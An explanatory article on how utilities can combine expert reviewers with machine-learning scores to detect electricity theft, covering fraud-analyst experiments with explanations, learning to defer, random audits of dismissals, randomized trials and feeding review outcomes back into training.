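Review of borderline scores is common in payment fraud. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an online retailer whose software approved the 82% of payments with the lowest scores and rejected the 3% with the highest. Analysts reviewed the payments in between, plus some others that the retailer's own rules selected. A utility needs a similar exception to its score cutoffs, because a house with a score of 0.90 may have been demolished. Anyone who knows such a fact should be able to send the flag to a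 reviewer, whatever its score.

Most utilities could sensibly start by reviewing borderline scores and cases with new facts, recording a first judgement, and asking for a checkable reason. These steps cost little, and together they produce records that the company can compare with inspection results.

### Do explanations help the reviewer?

Shapley values helped Naturgy's researchers find mistakes in their model, but a reviewer has the different task of deciding about one customer. The most relevant experiments took place at Feedzai, whose software screens payments for fraud.

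Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, showed real payments to three professional fraud analysts. The analysts first saw only the transaction data. The researchers then added the model's score, and finally an explanation listing the six features that most affected the score. They compared three explanation methods, including LIME and Shapley values.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts, each reviewing payments they had not seen before. They measured the revenue the retailer would lose through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

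| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Seconds per case | Revenue lost, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 60 | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 45 | 8.9% | 51 |
| Data, score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 43–50 | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 |
| Data, score and random features | Not tested | Not tested | 9.0% | 56 |

In the first experiment, the score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to little better than a coin toss. Adding explanations seemed to restore some of that accuracy, although the improvement over the score alone could be due to chance. But half the payments in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% of those the analysts normally reviewed. People who expect fraud to be rare will probably let too much through when it is that common.

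The second experiment kept the real 15% and used 500 payments for each version. It also let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague, as they did at work. The score again made them faster. The researchers counted ten minutes for each case passed on, so passing on fewer cases saved about 22 of the 28 seconds. The score did not significantly reduce the revenue lost.

Explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions, and a list of randomly chosen features did about as well as a real explanation. Yet the analysts were more often sure of their decisions when they had a real explanation. Accuracy would have been a poor guide here too, because approving every payment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any version.

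With only three analysts, neither experiment can settle the question. The analysts also saw the versions in a fixed order, so practice could have affected the results. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) have since reached a similar conclusion in a larger study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. They collected 3,735 reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, and compared eight ways of calculating Shapley values against showing no explanation. They randomized the order and adjusted for case difficulty. None of the eight reliably improved accuracy, though the estimates don't rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm. Three clearly raised people's confidence.

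Two other studies are more favourable to explanations. *XGuardian* (2026), on detecting cheats in a shooting game, reports that explanations helped reviewers work faster without misleading them, but the test involved only four reviewers and six cases. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed experiments on judging online reviews. Explanations helped people spot fake hotel reviews, which they found hard to do alone. Explanations helped little when people judged whether a product review was positive, because they added little that people couldn't see for themselves.

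That difference applies to a theft review. An explanation can't show an expert that the customer has moved abroad. It might keep her from counting the same evidence twice, but none of these experiments tested that directly, and it's discouraging that they found no gain in accuracy. The child-welfare workers' success with miscalculated scores in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study suggests that a company should show reviewers the meter readings and work orders first. The company should keep showing explanations only if they improve results in its own tests.

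### Learning to defer

Reviewing only borderline scores assumes that experts do better than the model wherever the model is unsure. But an odd consumption curve may puzzle both, while an expert who knows a fishing port well may beat the model there even when its score is 0.90. Learning to defer is a method for estimating who is likely to decide a particular case best. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, describe a version for fraud teams, which a utility could adapt in four steps:

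1. Train a model on past cases to estimate each customer's probability of NTL.
2. Train a second model on the experts' past decisions to estimate how likely each expert is to be wrong about a given kind of case.
3. Use these estimates and the cost of each kind of mistake to calculate the expected loss if the model decides, and if each expert does.
4. Assign the whole batch so that the total expected loss is as low as possible and no expert gets more files than she has time for.

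For a single flag, the calculation in the third step is:

expected loss = probability of a needless visit × its cost + probability of missing NTL × the gain forgone

Suppose again that a visit costs €120 and finding a case of NTL brings in €600. A needless visit loses €120, and missing a case forgoes €480. A holiday flat scores 0.30. If the model decides, it sends a crew, and the expected loss is 0.7 × €120, or €84. Judging by her record, Ana sends crews to 20% of clean holiday flats and dismisses 10% of those with NTL. Her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.2 × €120 + 0.3 × 0.1 × €480, or about €31.

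Two other flags are waiting, and Ana and Boris each have time for one file (all figures are invented).

| Flag | Model decides | Ana decides | Boris decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday flat | €84 | €31 | €75 |
| Bakery | €90 | €30 | €40 |
| Workshop | €50 | €45 | €70 |

If Ana takes the flat, Boris the bakery and the model the workshop, the total is €121. If Ana takes the bakery instead, the total is at least €155, even though she is the best choice for every flag and best of all with the bakery. Boris is nearly as good as Ana with bakeries but much worse with flats, so she is more useful on the flat.

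Alves and colleagues tested their method on artificial bank account applications and teams of nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. Each simulated analyst's chance of a mistake depended on the recorded features and the model's score, so the method could predict that chance from those data. Real experts may be harder to predict, because their advantage often comes from unrecorded facts.

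The method requires a record of who decided each past case, what they decided and the true outcome. One expert's decision per case is enough, but the simulation used about 2,900 decisions from each analyst. At 600 to 800 cases a month, a Croatian investigator would make that many in four or five months. The company would still not know whether the customers she dismissed, who made up 56% of the resolved cases in the trial, had NTL. Without those outcomes, the second model can't estimate how often she misses it.

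The simulated analysts also received their cases at random. If a manager gives one analyst the hardest files, her error rate will look worse than it should unless the recorded features capture the difficulty. When she leaves, the company has to estimate her successor's error rate from scratch. Most utilities would do better to begin with a few broad groups of cases, such as holiday flats and closed businesses, and find out whether the reviewers' mistakes or the model's cost less in each.

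### Visiting a random sample of dismissals

A company can find out what its reviewers miss by sending crews to a small random sample of the customers they dismissed. If 10% of dismissed customers had NTL, the chance of finding none in 30 visits would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that the true share is below about 10%.

Under the rule of three, if n cases contain no events, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this rule for side effects of medicines. The limit rises quickly once the crews find any theft.

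| NTL cases in 30 visits | Share found | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | About 10% |
| 1 | 3% | 15% |
| 3 | 10% | 24% |

With a break-even probability of 20%, a company with spare crews could be fairly confident in its dismissals after finding one case or none. After finding three, it would need a larger sample. Ten cases in 100 visits, for example, would give a limit of about 16%. In Croatia, where break-even was 11% assuming €200 per case, 30 visits would have been just enough if inspectors had found no cases.

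Software should draw the sample after the reviewer has made her decision, so that she can't steer it towards customers she is sure about. The company should mix the sampled addresses into the crews' normal lists without marking them, because a technician who knows that an expert expects no theft may look less carefully. Even careful technicians miss some NTL. If they find only 80% of it, the limit of about 10% becomes 12%.

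Even if few of the dismissed customers have NTL, the loss can be large if one of those few is a factory. The company can give customers with large potential recoveries a higher chance of being checked, as long as it records each customer's chance and allows for it in the calculation.

### Testing the whole review

A clean sample shows that the reviewers rarely dismiss NTL. It doesn't show that the customers they chose instead were any better than the next ones on the model's list. A randomised trial can answer that question, in the following way:

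1. Divide all customers at random into two halves before anyone reads a file.
2. In one half, visit the customers with the highest scores.
3. In the other half, let experts dismiss flags and add customers, then make the same number of visits.
4. Mix the two lists so that crews don't know which customers the experts reviewed.
5. Compare the hit rates, the recovered energy and the total cost, including the reviewers' time.

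The first step covers all customers, not just flagged ones, so that the experts can add people the model ranked low. The number of visits depends on how small a difference the company wants to detect:

visits per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of mistaking luck for a real difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference if it exists (80% power). To detect a rise from 40% to 48%, the company needs 7.84 × 0.4896 ÷ 0.0064, or about 600 visits per group. If the review raises the hit rate only to 44%, it needs about 2,400 per group.

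The company would make most of these visits anyway, so the trial is less expensive than it looks. But an eight-point rise in the hit rate is a lot to expect. If reviewers replace one visit in five, the customers they add must have a hit rate 40 points higher than those they remove to raise the overall rate by eight points.

A cheaper test compares only the customers on whom the two lists differ. The company saves the model's list before the review, then visits random samples of the customers the reviewers removed and those they added in their place. If 20% of the first group and 40% of the second have NTL, about 80 visits to each group are enough for 80% power. If the reviewers replace one visit in five, the same difference would raise the overall hit rate by only four percentage points, which the full trial would need 2,400 visits per group to detect. At a break-even probability of 0.20,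 the 80 extra visits to removed customers would also cover their cost on average.

The full trial measures some effects that the cheaper test misses. For instance, a reviewer's note might help the crew find a hidden cable, or the review might take so long that a thief has time to restore the meter. A large utility could start with the cheaper test and run the full trial later.

Either test should run for several campaigns, because reviewers change with practice. The reviewers in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study became faster as they completed more cases. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers the design of experiments in which people use an algorithm repeatedly. The company should also choose its main measure in advance. If it chooses recovered energy, the test will probably need more visits, since a few large cases can decide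 the result.

### Feeding overrides back into the model

Review records can improve the next model, but only if the company treats a dismissal as an unknown result. In an invented example, the model flags 150 holiday flats. Crews visit 50 and find NTL in 20, while reviewers dismiss the other 100, of which 12 have NTL. The true share of flagged flats with NTL is 32 out of 150, or 21%, just above break-even.

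| How the company records the 100 dismissals | NTL share in the training data |
|---|---|
| As "no theft" | 20 of 150, or 13% |
| Leaves them out | 20 of 50, or 40% |
| Visits a random 25, finds 3 cases, and counts each visit four times | 32 of 150, or 21% |

If the company records the dismissals as "no theft", the next model will probably score holiday flats below break-even and stop recommending them for inspection, so nobody will discover the mistake. The model will also seem to agree with the reviewers more often, but only because it has learned to copy them. Leaving the dismissals out causes the opposite error, scores that are too high, because the model then learns only from cases the reviewers chose to inspect (the selective labels problem).

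Only the random sample gives the right answer in this example. Each sampled flat counts four times because the company visited one dismissed flat in four. In practice, a sample of 25 could easily contain one case or five, so the company should combine several campaigns before relying on the result.

The reasons for overrides can also improve the model. If the same reason keeps appearing, such as a change from electric to gas heating, the company can collect that fact for every customer and train the model on it. It should store each fact with the date it became known, so the next model doesn't train on something staff discovered only during the visit.

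### A record form and one launderette

The form below records enough information for all these checks. The last column is filled in for an invented case, a flagged launderette whose monthly consumption fell from 3,000 kWh to 1,000 kWh in January.

| Field | Who fills it in | Launderette |
|---|---|---|
| Flag and model version | Software | Flag 212, May model |
| First estimate, before seeing the score | Reviewer | 25% |
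| Score | Software | 0.34 |
| Fact the model did not use | Reviewer | Owner replaced his electric dryers with gas ones |
| Source and date | Reviewer | Owner's letter, 12 January |
| How she checked that it is still true | Reviewer | Photograph from the owner, 6 May |
| How much of the drop it explains | Reviewer | 1,500 of 2,000 kWh |
| Reason code | Reviewer | Change of equipment |
| Final estimate and decision | Reviewer | 11%, dismiss |
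| Minutes spent | Software | 14 |
| Result before any visit | Software | Unknown |
| Chance of a check visit | Software | 1 in 5, selected |
| Result of the visit | Technician | Faulty meter, 2,000 kWh unbilled |

The reviewer assumed that, among customers with this score, such a letter is a quarter as common in NTL cases as in clean ones. The odds of NTL therefore fell from 34:66 to 8.5:66, a probability of about 11%. A visit costs €120 and a case is worth €600, so a visit would lose about €50 on average, and she dismissed the flag.

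Software then selected the launderette for a check. The technician, who didn't know that anyone had dismissed it, found the gas dryers but also found that, through no fault of the owner, the meter was no longer recording one of the three wires that supplied the building. The launderette was using 1,500 kWh a month, and the meter recorded only two thirds of it. Over four months, the company had failed to bill 2,000 kWh.

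One such result doesn't prove that the reviewer made a bad decision, because she expected about one in nine of these customers to have NTL. But her entry shows that the dryers didn't account for 500 kWh a month, exactly the amount the meter was failing to record. The company enters the case in the training data as NTL and counts it five times, since the launderette had a one-in-five chance of selection. It can also compare other sampled dismissals in which the reason explained the whole drop with those in which it explained only part. If NTL is much more common in the second group, reviewers should stop treating a partial explanation as enough.
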